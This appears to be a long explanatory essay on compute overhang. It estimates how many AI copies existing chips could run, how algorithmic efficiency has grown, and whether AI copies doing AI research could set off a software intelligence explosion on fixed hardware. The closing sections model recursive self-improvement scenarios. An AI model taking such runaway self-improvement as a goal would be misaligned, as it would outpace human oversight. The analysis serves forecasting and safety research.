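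*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs of the same type. At the same rate per GPU, that cluster could run about 105,000 copies. If training took two months, the formula gives about 410,000 copies at that speed, roughly four times too many. Part of the gap arises because the formula leaves out the computation needed to read users' prompts. The test covers short texts and a model with a small cache, so a fourfold reduction is probably near the low end of the likely range.

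Faster copies cost more to run because each GPU produces fewer tokens in total. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports a peak of 1,376 tokens per second per GPU, but only 74 when every user must receive 50 tokens per second. For the H200, which has more memory, *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, also from SemiAnalysis, reports a peak of 2,965 and 982 at the required speed. The two tests used different serving software, so the extra memory may explain only part of the improvement. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off between the cost of a token and the speed of one copy, and includes the network between chips as another limit. For DeepSeek-V3, Zhao and colleagues calculate that each copy could produce at most 67 tokens per second with an ordinary data-centre network and about 1,200 with a much faster one from Nvidia. The slower network would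 rule out copies that work at 100 times the speed of a person's internal monologue, the fast end of Amodei's range.

Designers have made caches much smaller. DeepSeek-V3 needs 70 KB per token, compared with 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B. At a million tokens of context, the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) needs a tenth of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 890 bytes per token for the cache that covers the full context. At that size, the 500 GB in the example above could hold about 4,400 caches of 128,000 tokens each, instead of 11. However, the new model's parameters would take up far more space than Llama's. DeepSeek acknowledges that its compression could harm performance in situations it hasn't tested.

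Operators can also discard part of the cache. *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which 16 copies of a 14-billion-parameter model ran on one GPU and wrote about 16,000 tokens each. Limiting each cache to 2,048 tokens raised the total speed from 133 to 411 tokens per second. Singh warns that discarded data cannot be recovered, and that performance drops abruptly on tasks that depend on arbitrary details from earlier in the text.

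The 36-fold cut in the table therefore applies to a 2024 design. If the first AGI has a cache like that of V4.1-Flash, storing caches will hardly limit the number of copies, but it could become a limit again if the AGI needs a much richer working memory than current models have.

### Thinking takes tokens

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, so one copy may do much less work than one person. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 usually uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At 40 tokens per second, that takes between 42 minutes and 7 hours. So at any given moment, 145,000 copies would do the work of 21,000 to 209,000 people on tasks the model can do.

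Long reasoning also takes up more memory for longer. A copy that writes ten times as many tokens stays on the chip ten times as long, and if it started with little text, its average cache is ten times bigger. Memory use multiplied by time can therefore rise a hundredfold for one task.

DeepSeek measured how much its V4.1-Flash model gains from extra tokens. Raising the model's effort setting from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%. Its score on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, rose from 66.0% to 74.2%. The model wrote roughly 2.5 times as many tokens to achieve these gains. Settings of 60 to 80 gave most of the improvement for less than half of the tokens used at 100. An operator with limited chips could therefore run about twice as many tasks by giving up a few points of accuracy.

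Developers can therefore trade training compute for running compute. They can train a stronger model that needs few tokens to answer, or a weaker one that reaches the same answer by generating more. This works for some abilities but not others. In the *DeepSeek-V4* report, the model with 13 billion active parameters matches the one with 49 billion on reasoning tasks when given a larger thinking budget, but it remains behind on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks.

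Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson studied the trade-off between compute for training and compute for running models in 2023. Ege Erdil argued in 2024 that a developer who can freely trade one for the other should spend comparable amounts on each. Such a developer would own about as many chips for running its models as for training them, so it could start more copies.

The trade-off can also shrink the overhang. Suppose a developer trains a network of fixed size on a tenth of the usual data in the usual time, and compensates by having the model write ten times as many tokens per task. The training cluster is a tenth as big, so it can run a tenth as many copies. Each copy finishes a tenth as many tasks, so the cluster completes a hundredth of the work. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that the first human-level systems may be costly to run. A developer in a hurry has good reason to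 build such a system, because using more tokens per task may reach human level before the developer can afford a bigger training run.

Running costs are hard to predict. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 could do an hour of a programmer's work for $1 to $10, while the programmer would earn $50 to $100. By that estimate, tasks within a model's ability were already cheap, and the expensive ones would be those at the edge of its ability. High costs may also not last long. According to a September 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023. At that rate, running costs that were 100 times too high would fall to an acceptable level in less than two years.

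### The chips already have other work

When training ends, the developer has other uses for the cluster, such as the next training run, research experiments or serving customers. Josh You told the publication Transformer in 2025 that a main training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, and called that "pretty irresponsible" because the company needed the chips for customers and experiments.

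By April 2026 the competition for chips had become severe, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which draws on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. The price of renting one of Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips had risen from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months. Anthropic's programming interface for Claude was available 98.95% of the time over 90 days, so it was down for almost 23 hours. The usual standard among cloud providers, 99.99%, would allow 13 minutes. OpenAI decided to close its video app Sora, partly to free chips for coding and business products. GitHub, Anthropic and the coding company Windsurf all introduced or changed usage limits.

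Much of the demand came from agents, models that work through long tasks with tools. OpenAI's programming interface handled 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion by the end of March. Companies also couldn't add chips quickly, because power supplies for 2026 were already committed, according to the head of the cloud company Vultr.

Steve Newman's *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) describes how the AI industry went from a surplus of computing power to a shortage. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mainly for video games, and could switch to making AI chips. Huge amounts of text were already digital, and most office work was done on computers. Companies used these resources so quickly that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022.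 By spring 2026, Anthropic had accidentally made its coding agent worse at least three times while trying to free up capacity.

Newman's overhang consisted of manufacturing capacity, data and potential customers that the AI industry had not yet used. A chip shortage is good evidence that companies have used up much of that overhang, but much weaker evidence against a *hardware* overhang, which doesn't require idle chips. A busy chip can run a new model as soon as its owner decides that the new model is worth more than the chip's current work. As an example of chips moving to better uses, Newman cites xAI, which could not make full use of its Colossus 1 data centre and was handing it over to Anthropic.

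The shortage mostly affects the cost of copies. At $4.08 per chip-hour, renting 24,000 chips for a year costs about $860 million. That is about $700 per copy if the chips run 1.2 million copies, and $26,000 if they run 33,000. These costs are probably too high, because the rental price is for Blackwell chips, while both copy counts assume slower H100s. A copy that could do a professional's job around the clock would be worth far more than either amount, so its developer would have good reason to interrupt other services, though contracts with customers might slow the change.

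Counts of working agents are still modest. Anthropic reported about 30,000 running at once on its main internal platform in September 2026. Running 30,000 copies would take about 600 GPUs at the rate of DeepSeek's service, or about 22,000 at 11 long-context copies per server. The count shows that a single company can already find work for tens of thousands of agents, but not how many its hardware could run.

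### Do many copies add up?

An overhang allows many copies to run at once but doesn't give any one copy more time, so its effect depends on whether a job can be divided. Readers of devrandom's post disagreed about how well copies would work together. Some expected copies of one model to cooperate unusually well, since a developer can train one of them on something new and give the update to all. Others thought that identical copies would share blind spots and lack the diversity that benefits human groups. One reader compared a group of copies to a human organisation, which gets more done than an individual but is not much smarter.

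DeepSeek compared teams of V4.1-Flash agents with single agents on a small scale. In each team, a lead agent could create teammates, assign them parts of a programming task and exchange messages with them, while all of them edited the same files. On 172 tasks from ProgramBench, a test of programming ability, 30.0% of the teams' attempts came close to a full score within eight hours, compared with 20.4% of the single agent's. On the harder FrontierSWE tasks, teams averaged 32.9% after 20 hours and single agents 28.2%. Teams did better at every deadline in both tests.

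The team and the single agent had the same amount of time, but the team could use more tokens, so the result doesn't show that several copies use compute more efficiently than one. It also compares the best team setups DeepSeek observed with the best single-agent results it had, and DeepSeek calls the result preliminary. Equal time is still the relevant comparison for an overhang, because the developer already has the spare chips and wants results sooner.

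The teams also needed training to work together. DeepSeek rewarded the model for delegating and communicating, and penalised it for unnecessary waiting. A developer that wants a million copies to work together may have to train them to do so too. The gain from small teams on tasks lasting hours is weak evidence about groups of that size.

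## How better algorithms get more from existing hardware

A better training method can have the same effect as adding chips. Suppose a company needs 24,000 chips for 90 days to train a model, and its researchers then find a way to train an equally good one with a third of the calculation. The company can now train that model in 90 days on 8,000 chips. Or it can use all 24,000 chips for 90 days to train a better model, one that would have needed 72,000 chips with the old method.

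Forecasters describe this gain with the term *effective compute*:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of operations the chips perform, measured in FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency is how many times more compute an older reference method would need for the same result, which is 3 in the example. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* applies the term to training and counts better training data as well as better algorithms, since both reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. An algorithmic overhang exists when effective compute could rise quickly on chips people already own.

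The number of copies those chips can run rises less than effective compute does, and sometimes doesn't rise at all. If the company cuts parameters and training tokens by the same factor, following the Chinchilla rule, a threefold saving in training compute shrinks the network by a factor of about 1.7, and the same chips can run that many times more copies. If the new method only reduces the amount of training text the network needs, each copy takes as much compute to run as before.

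### Chess on old computers

Chess provides unusually clear measurements because programmers have worked on the game since the 1950s and its players share a rating scale, called Elo. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about ten points for each one the opponent scores. In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) continued a project that its pseudonymous writer had begun in 2020 by asking how slow a computer could have beaten Kasparov if it had run a modern program.

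Deep Blue had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chips built for chess. For the modern program, hippke chose Stockfish 8, which plays at about 3,400 Elo on recent hardware. Stockfish picks its moves by examining many possible positions, so hippke could imitate a slower computer by limiting how many it examined. To rate each speed, hippke ran about 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8 played slower versions of itself and several older programs. hippke then used published benchmarks to find which processors could reach each speed and what year they went on sale.

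Stockfish 8 needed about 68 MIPS (million instructions per second) to play at Kasparov's level of 2,850. The Intel 486 DX4, a desktop processor from 1994, delivers about 70. An ordinary desktop computer could therefore have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue beat him, if anyone had known how to write the program. The gap between what the hardware allowed and what the programs of the time achieved peaked at slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute. The gap was smaller on even older machines, because a very slow computer plays badly whatever program it runs.

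The 1994 date is probably a little early. The simulated 486 had 1 GB of memory, which was extremely rare at the time, and a MIPS rating is an imperfect measure of how fast a processor runs Stockfish. hippke estimates that correcting for both would make the date two or three years later at most, so a desktop computer would still have matched Kasparov at about the time of the Deep Blue match.

Programs that use neural networks performed worse on slow hardware. Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates positions with a neural network, reached about 3,000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium, while Stockfish 8 needed half as much compute to reach that level. Some older machines can't run a large network at all. If the first AGI similarly depends on the newest kind of chip, the world's stock of older chips will add little to the hardware overhang.

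In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered prizes for a fuller set of experiments. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) points out that programmers design chess programs for the computers they have. A new program may therefore beat an old one partly because it makes better use of a fast machine, an advantage that would disappear on a slow one. Christiano proposed measuring this effect with two matches. The first would measure how little compute the new program needs to beat the old one running on its original hardware. The second would measure how much compute the old program needs to keep up with the new one running on modern hardware. In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new program wins with 1% of the old hardware, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware.

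The follow-up by hippke partly separates the contributions of hardware and algorithms to progress in computer chess. From 2013 to 2021, good desktop processors became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times more compute to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. Together, these gains multiplied effective compute by 256 in eight years, with five doublings from algorithms and three from hardware. In a ranking of many programs, Stockfish 13 was 379 Elo points ahead of Stockfish 3, and running Stockfish 3 with 8 times more compute closed half of that gap. When the two versions played only each other, the gap was 631 points, and the extra compute closed 30% of it.

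Over a longer period, the measured improvement in chess algorithms depends heavily on the level of play. Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on the same modern machine. It drew 18 and lost the rest, which puts it about 941 Elo points behind. Stockfish 13 could match Rebel while examining only an 800th as many positions per move. Rebel had gained about 274 points from running on hardware 200 times faster than its original computer. If it kept gaining at that rate, it would need tens of millions of times more compute to catch up with Stockfish, and probably more, since each doubling of compute adds fewer points than the one before. The measured improvement is therefore 800-fold at Rebel's level and many-million-fold at Stockfish's, though much of the larger figure comes from adaptation to faster computers.

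These comparisons also credit algorithms with gains that come partly from the compute used in training. Since version 12, Stockfish has judged positions with a neural network, which took compute to train. One of Christiano's readers gave a stronger example from the board game Go. The program KataGo can play at a strong amateur level on a single processor core, which older programs can't do even on a large cluster, but the computers of the 1990s couldn't have trained its network.

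A more basic objection, from a reader of the 2020 experiment, is that it proves only that there was a gap in 1994 between what a desktop computer did and what it could have done with better software, which was enough to beat Kasparov. It doesn't prove that there is a gap now. Today's programs may already be close to the best possible, or somebody may yet find a much better one, and the experiment sets no upper limit on the improvement. Some problems never had a gap. The obvious way to add two whole numbers is nearly optimal, so no later discovery could have made old computers much better at addition.

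*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), which covers more than 100 families of algorithms, supports the objection. Some families improved enormously, but many stagnated. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the families already known, and the rate fell in later decades. Some algorithms may have reached their theoretical optimum, or researchers may have found the easy improvements first. Nobody can infer the size of today's algorithmic overhang in AI from chess alone.

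### Logic problems and production plans

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) directly compared the effects of better hardware and better algorithms on solving SAT problems. Solving a SAT problem means finding out whether some combination of true and false values makes a long logical formula true. The study ran programs from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 Pentium III, and programs from 1996 to 2003 on a server bought in 2019. Each program had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

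| Programs | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three old programs (1996–2003) | 37, 48 and 73 solved | 93, 71 and 76 solved |
| Three new programs (2016–2019) | 77, 98 and 106 solved | 195, 190 and 188 solved |

The new programs on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, and the old programs on the new computer solved 80. Both teams score 124 if each gets credit for every problem that at least one of its programs solved. Twenty years of better algorithms improved results about as much as twenty years of better hardware, or slightly more.

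The contest also supports Christiano's point about adaptation. MapleSat19, which won a major competition in 2019, was the best program on the new computer but the worst of the three modern programs on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it for modern hardware. Twenty years of faster chips barely helped Grasp, a program from 1996, which solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one. The choice of problems may also have affected the result, because the researchers left out very large modern ones that the 1999 computer could not have handled.

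Algorithms contributed a larger share of the speed-up on the production-planning benchmark mentioned earlier, which advisers to the US president cited in a 2010 report. Counted in doublings, algorithms account for 61% of the 43-million-fold speed-up and hardware for the other 39%.

That example is unusual even for its own field. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews a later comparison of programs from about 2001 and 2020 for linear programming, the mathematics behind many such plans. Better algorithms made these calculations 9 times faster, or 50 times faster when some quantities had to be whole numbers, while better hardware made them 20 times faster. The new programs also solved in minutes many problems that the old ones could not solve in 24 hours, an improvement that a single speed-up figure does not show.

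All of these experiments run a finished algorithm on older hardware, but discovering that algorithm may have required fast computers. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that if compute had stayed expensive, most algorithmic ideas would never have appeared, because researchers find them by trial and error and would have run far fewer experiments. If this is right, progress can't be split into separate shares for algorithms and hardware, and an algorithmic overhang can be hard to use without spare compute for research.

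### Estimates for neural networks

For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated efficiency from 231 models released between 2012 and 2023, using their scores on standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data, and let both inputs grow in value over time:

L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

L is the average error in predicting the next token, E is the part of the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the data. N_eff and D_eff are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, each multiplied by a factor that rises exponentially with the model's release date. A newer model therefore counts as having more parameters and data than it does, and the size of this increase measures algorithmic progress.

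The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7 times per year. From 2014 to 2023, this compounds to roughly 22,000 times, while physical compute grew about a million times. The researchers warn against relying on the 22,000 figure because they saw no gain of even 10,000 times in their data.

Most of the algorithmic improvement came from learning more from each token. Better use of data accounts for about 17% of the total improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3, and better use of parameters accounts for 2%. Bigger networks and more data account for the rest. Learning more from each token reduces the computing power needed to train a network but not to run each copy, unless the developer uses the saving to train a smaller network for longer.

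Other estimates from these years agree fairly well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the eight-month halving time with Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4 times per year and with a figure of about 3 times per year that researchers derived from the prices of open models. Epoch AI calculates a similar gain of 2 to 5 times per year from a single pair of models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, although both took the same amount of compute to train.

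Two studies from December 2025 found faster progress. One of them, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), placed models that had never taken the same test on a common scale. It gave each of 179 models an ability score and each of 38 benchmarks a difficulty score, choosing the values that best predicted 1,324 actual results. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The study's estimates of efficiency gains were somewhat higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

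The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of superintelligence, published a much higher figure. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. For each of several levels, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the level with less training compute than any model before them. The median estimate is that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 per year, while an average with subjective weights gives a factor of 60. The author forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

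How much this matters can be seen from the 24,000-chip training run at the start of this section:

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Chips needed a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Main training runs, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 8,900 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training, including post-training | 10 times (2 to 50) | 2,400 (480 to 12,000) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, including post-training, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 400 to 1,500 |

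Part of the difference comes from what the estimates include. The 2024 study leaves out post-training, while MIRI includes it, and reasoning models improved quickly in the years MIRI covers. A reader of the post's LessWrong version thought the figure was too high, partly because developers of later models had done more to raise their benchmark scores, and also listed reasoning training as a source of bias. The author replied that a new kind of training still counts as algorithmic progress, but conceded that the comparison might be unfair if this training saves training compute by using more compute per answer.

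MIRI also measures progress in matching existing models, which is easier than being the first to reach their performance. A developer can match an existing model by training on its output, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of an earlier model, BERT, and took 3% of the compute to train. That saving was possible only because BERT had already been trained. Distillation can't fully explain the fast progress, though, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress.

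The statistics are also weak. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so a trend line may be based on only a handful of models, and the error ranges of published estimates run from 1.1 to 300 times per year. The 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill says this could make its estimate up to nine times too high. Epoch AI's figure of 10 times per year is, its author admits, a guess that might change from one day to the next.

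A figure this high is also hard to explain by algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10 times per year would make training DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient, but their designs don't differ nearly that much. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the gain, since developers replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered text and with synthetic examples aimed at the tasks that matter. Another possible explanation is that a few methods help more as training runs grow.

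### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed one improvement at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. The gains also overlapped, so the modern network was 7.9 times more efficient than an older design, not the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

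The LSTM, an older design, reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Modern language models are transformers, which use attention instead. When the researchers trained both kinds at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The trend gives a factor of 352 when extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the researchers use as typical of notable models in 2023. Switching to the Chinchilla rule from an earlier rule that favoured bigger networks over more data contributes another factor of 3.7, and the improvements that work equally well at any scale together contribute only 2.6. Multiplying the three factors gives a gain in efficiency of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times per year since 2012.

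At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period is perhaps 20 times, which is less than the improvement in hardware. An owner of very weak computers would therefore gain little from modern methods, just as Stockfish's advantage shrank on the oldest machines. But 10¹⁶ FLOP is a tiny amount today, and one H100 performs it in 36 seconds at the speed in devrandom's example. At that speed, the same chip could perform 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in about a year and a half, and a server with eight of them could do so in under ten weeks. Dependence on scale limits what better algorithms can achieve on old hardware, but it does little to limit anyone who can buy a modern server.

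A method that looks mediocre in a small experiment may prove to be a breakthrough in a large one, and some methods may even do worse than existing ones at small scale. Researchers without large clusters could have such a method and not know it. Part of today's algorithmic overhang may therefore be ideas that researchers have published but not yet tried with enough compute.

Measured progress in such cases depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers, all with the same mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs of the same compute, but it doesn't rise relative to ordinary transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as those. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes a similar problem in image recognition, where the result depends on the performance target.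 Early models can reach an easy target with more compute, which makes better algorithms look unimportant. When the target is hard, algorithms appear to explain nearly all the progress.

The evidence for large scale-dependent gains involves extrapolating a trend by five orders of magnitude, because the experiments were small. The networks had at most 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. A small error in the trend's slope would change the factor of 352 considerably. The researchers also didn't test better data or post-training.

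### Unused ability in a finished model

Some methods improve a model without another main training run. A developer can give it better instructions, let it use a calculator or a search engine, have it produce several answers and pick the best, or train it briefly on examples of good work. These methods work on existing models, so the gains may arrive within weeks of somebody finding the method.

In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed such methods in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. If adding a search engine raises a model's score as much as five times the training compute would have, the gain is 5. Most of the methods had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Methods that required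 additional training typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original run.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that switching from conventional to reasoning models improved performance about as much as using 10 times more compute in the main training run. But as Gundlach and colleagues note, reasoning models also take much more compute to run, so on the same chips a developer gets more capable copies of the model, though it completes fewer tasks at a time.

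Nobody knows how quickly post-training is improving overall, because developers publish too little about the compute they spend on it. The gains from separate methods can't simply be multiplied, because two methods may correct the same mistakes, and a gain of 20 on one benchmark may be much smaller on another. Most models can still probably do more than their first users get out of them, and a safety test at release measures only what the model can do with the methods available then. Outsiders can apply later methods themselves if the developer has published the parameters, and a developer that holds a model back can apply them before release.

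### More developers, and stronger leaders

Better algorithms have two effects, which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call the access effect and the performance effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which also helps the developers already in the lead.

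In their model, money i buys an amount of compute b = f_h(i), and that compute produces performance p = f_a(b). Cheaper hardware improves f_h and better algorithms improve f_a, so both raise the performance that a dollar buys. Between 2017 and 2021, for example, the cost of training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 to $5. Two years after GPT-3 appeared, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

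Suppose the leading developer trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and a smaller one can afford 10²⁴. If efficiency triples every year and neither buys more compute, the smaller developer reaches the leader's original level after about four years. If efficiency grows 10 times per year, this takes two years, and if it grows 60 times per year, just over one. The leader's effective compute also grows a hundredfold in that time, so the leader is still ahead.

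The example assumes that both developers get the same methods at the same time and benefit equally. In practice, leaders keep some methods secret and have been increasing their spending faster than others. They also gain more from each method if the largest gains appear only at large scale. But a smaller developer can distill a stronger model, or skip training if the leader publishes its parameters. Leaders also gain less where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so being slightly better at this is worth almost nothing. But in direct competition, such as trading, even a small lead may be worth a great deal.

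If a dangerous ability requires very high performance, the largest developers will probably find it first, and the access effect will later make it available to many others. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to require early warnings from large developers and to use the time before the ability spreads to prepare. For instance, a leading developer's stronger model might find and repair security flaws before weaker models elsewhere can exploit them. In biotechnology, where defence may be much harder than attack, they think governments may have to prevent the ability from spreading at all.

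## When the copies do AI research

Most of the methods that make AI more efficient have so far come from human researchers, and developers can hire only so many good ones. A model that could do AI research would loosen that limit, because the chips used to train it could run many copies of it.

Suppose a developer finishes such a model on a cluster that can run 145,000 copies. The copies propose changes to the software, write the code, test it on some of the chips and study the results. If they find a way to run the model with half the computation, the same cluster can run 290,000 copies, which then look for the next improvement. If they find a better training method instead, the developer can use it to train a more capable model, whose copies take over the research. Neither route needs new chips. In the Forethought report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*,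 Eth and Davidson (2025) call the result a software intelligence explosion if progress keeps getting faster on a fixed amount of hardware.

The loop needs both a hardware overhang and an algorithmic overhang. If the first model capable of research needs so much computing power that the cluster can run only two copies, they will add little to a staff of thousands. If existing methods are already close to the best possible, even a million copies will find little to improve.

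Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's chips for running models could do the work of 2 million to 200 million top researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert-level model needs no more computing power to run than today's models. Eth and Davidson note that the number could be far lower at first if early systems need very long reasoning.

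### Does each round take less time than the last?

Each round of improvement enlarges the workforce, which speeds up the next discovery. But that discovery is also harder, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Eth and Davidson weigh these effects using r, the *returns to software research effort*, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips do twice as much useful thinking.

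If r is 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much effort as the one before. Twice as many copies are available to supply that effort, so the time per doubling stays the same. In general:

time for next doubling / time for last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2

The numerator is the growth in the effort required, and the denominator, 2, is the growth in the workforce. With r at 0.7, the effort required grows by a factor of 2.7 per round, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. With r at 3, it grows by a factor of only 1.26, so each doubling takes 63% as long as the last.

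Eth and Davidson assume for illustration that the first doubling takes a month. The table applies their numbers to the cluster above and counts every improvement as extra copies, although some would make the copies better instead.

| Doubling | Copies afterwards | Days if r = 0.7 | Days if r = 1 | Days if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290,000 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 580,000 | 41 | 30 | 19 |
| 3 | 1.2 million | 55 | 30 | 12 |
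| 4 | 2.3 million | 74 | 30 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 4.6 million | 100 | 30 | 4.8 |
| Total | | 300 | 150 | 73 |

If r is 3, the doublings get so short that the formula gives infinitely many of them by day 81. That can't happen, because there must be some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, and r will fall below 1 as software approaches that limit. Nobody knows how far the limit is above the first research-capable models.

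Even with an r below 1, the loop could be dangerous. In the slowest column, software still improves 32-fold in ten months. Eth and Davidson think this may be similar to how much leading AI systems now improve in a year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. The systems improving this fast would also already be able to replace AI researchers.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the research effort behind it grew. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for SAT solving.

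Eth and Davidson first raise these numbers to between 1 and 4, because the historical figures leave out most post-training and most new abilities, and each omission might double r. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more chips for experiments every year, while the loop has a fixed number. Both adjustments are judgements, and the final range includes values below and above 1.

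Chan and colleagues use later estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed near the central values and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation. Eth and Davidson co-wrote the paper, so it isn't independent support for their earlier report.

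The estimate of a year and a half depends on a questionable assumption about how much faster progress gets when the workforce grows, which the paper calls λ. In its model, the growth rate of software quality A is proportional to A^(λ − β), where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is λ/β. The calculation uses averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, yet Chan and colleagues also warn that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

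The existing estimates of r for AI also measure how much less compute *training* takes, while the loop depends on running more copies on the same chips, which more efficient training doesn't by itself make possible. To get around this, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, and they admit that the assumption is questionable.

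### Experiments need chips too

The copies can think of ideas, but testing those ideas takes compute. A chip can't run a copy and an experiment at the same time, so running more copies leaves less compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10%.

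Eth and Davidson reply that better methods also reduce the compute that experiments need. If researchers can train a model with a tenth of the compute, they can run ten times as many tests of that size. They can also learn from small tests, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. A large workforce could check each experiment for mistakes before running it, stop it as soon as the result was clear, or work on prompts and tools, which need little compute to test.

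Whether this reply succeeds depends on how big experiments have to be. Suppose a test is informative only if it uses at least 1% as much compute as the largest training run. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result and the developer keeps using all its chips, the largest run becomes twice as powerful. A test at 1% of that scale needs as many chips as before, so the developer can't run more tests than it could at the start, no matter how many copies it has. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow this way. This obstacle is much weaker if small experiments remain informative.

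Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive. As an inexpensive way to learn more, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much extra progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

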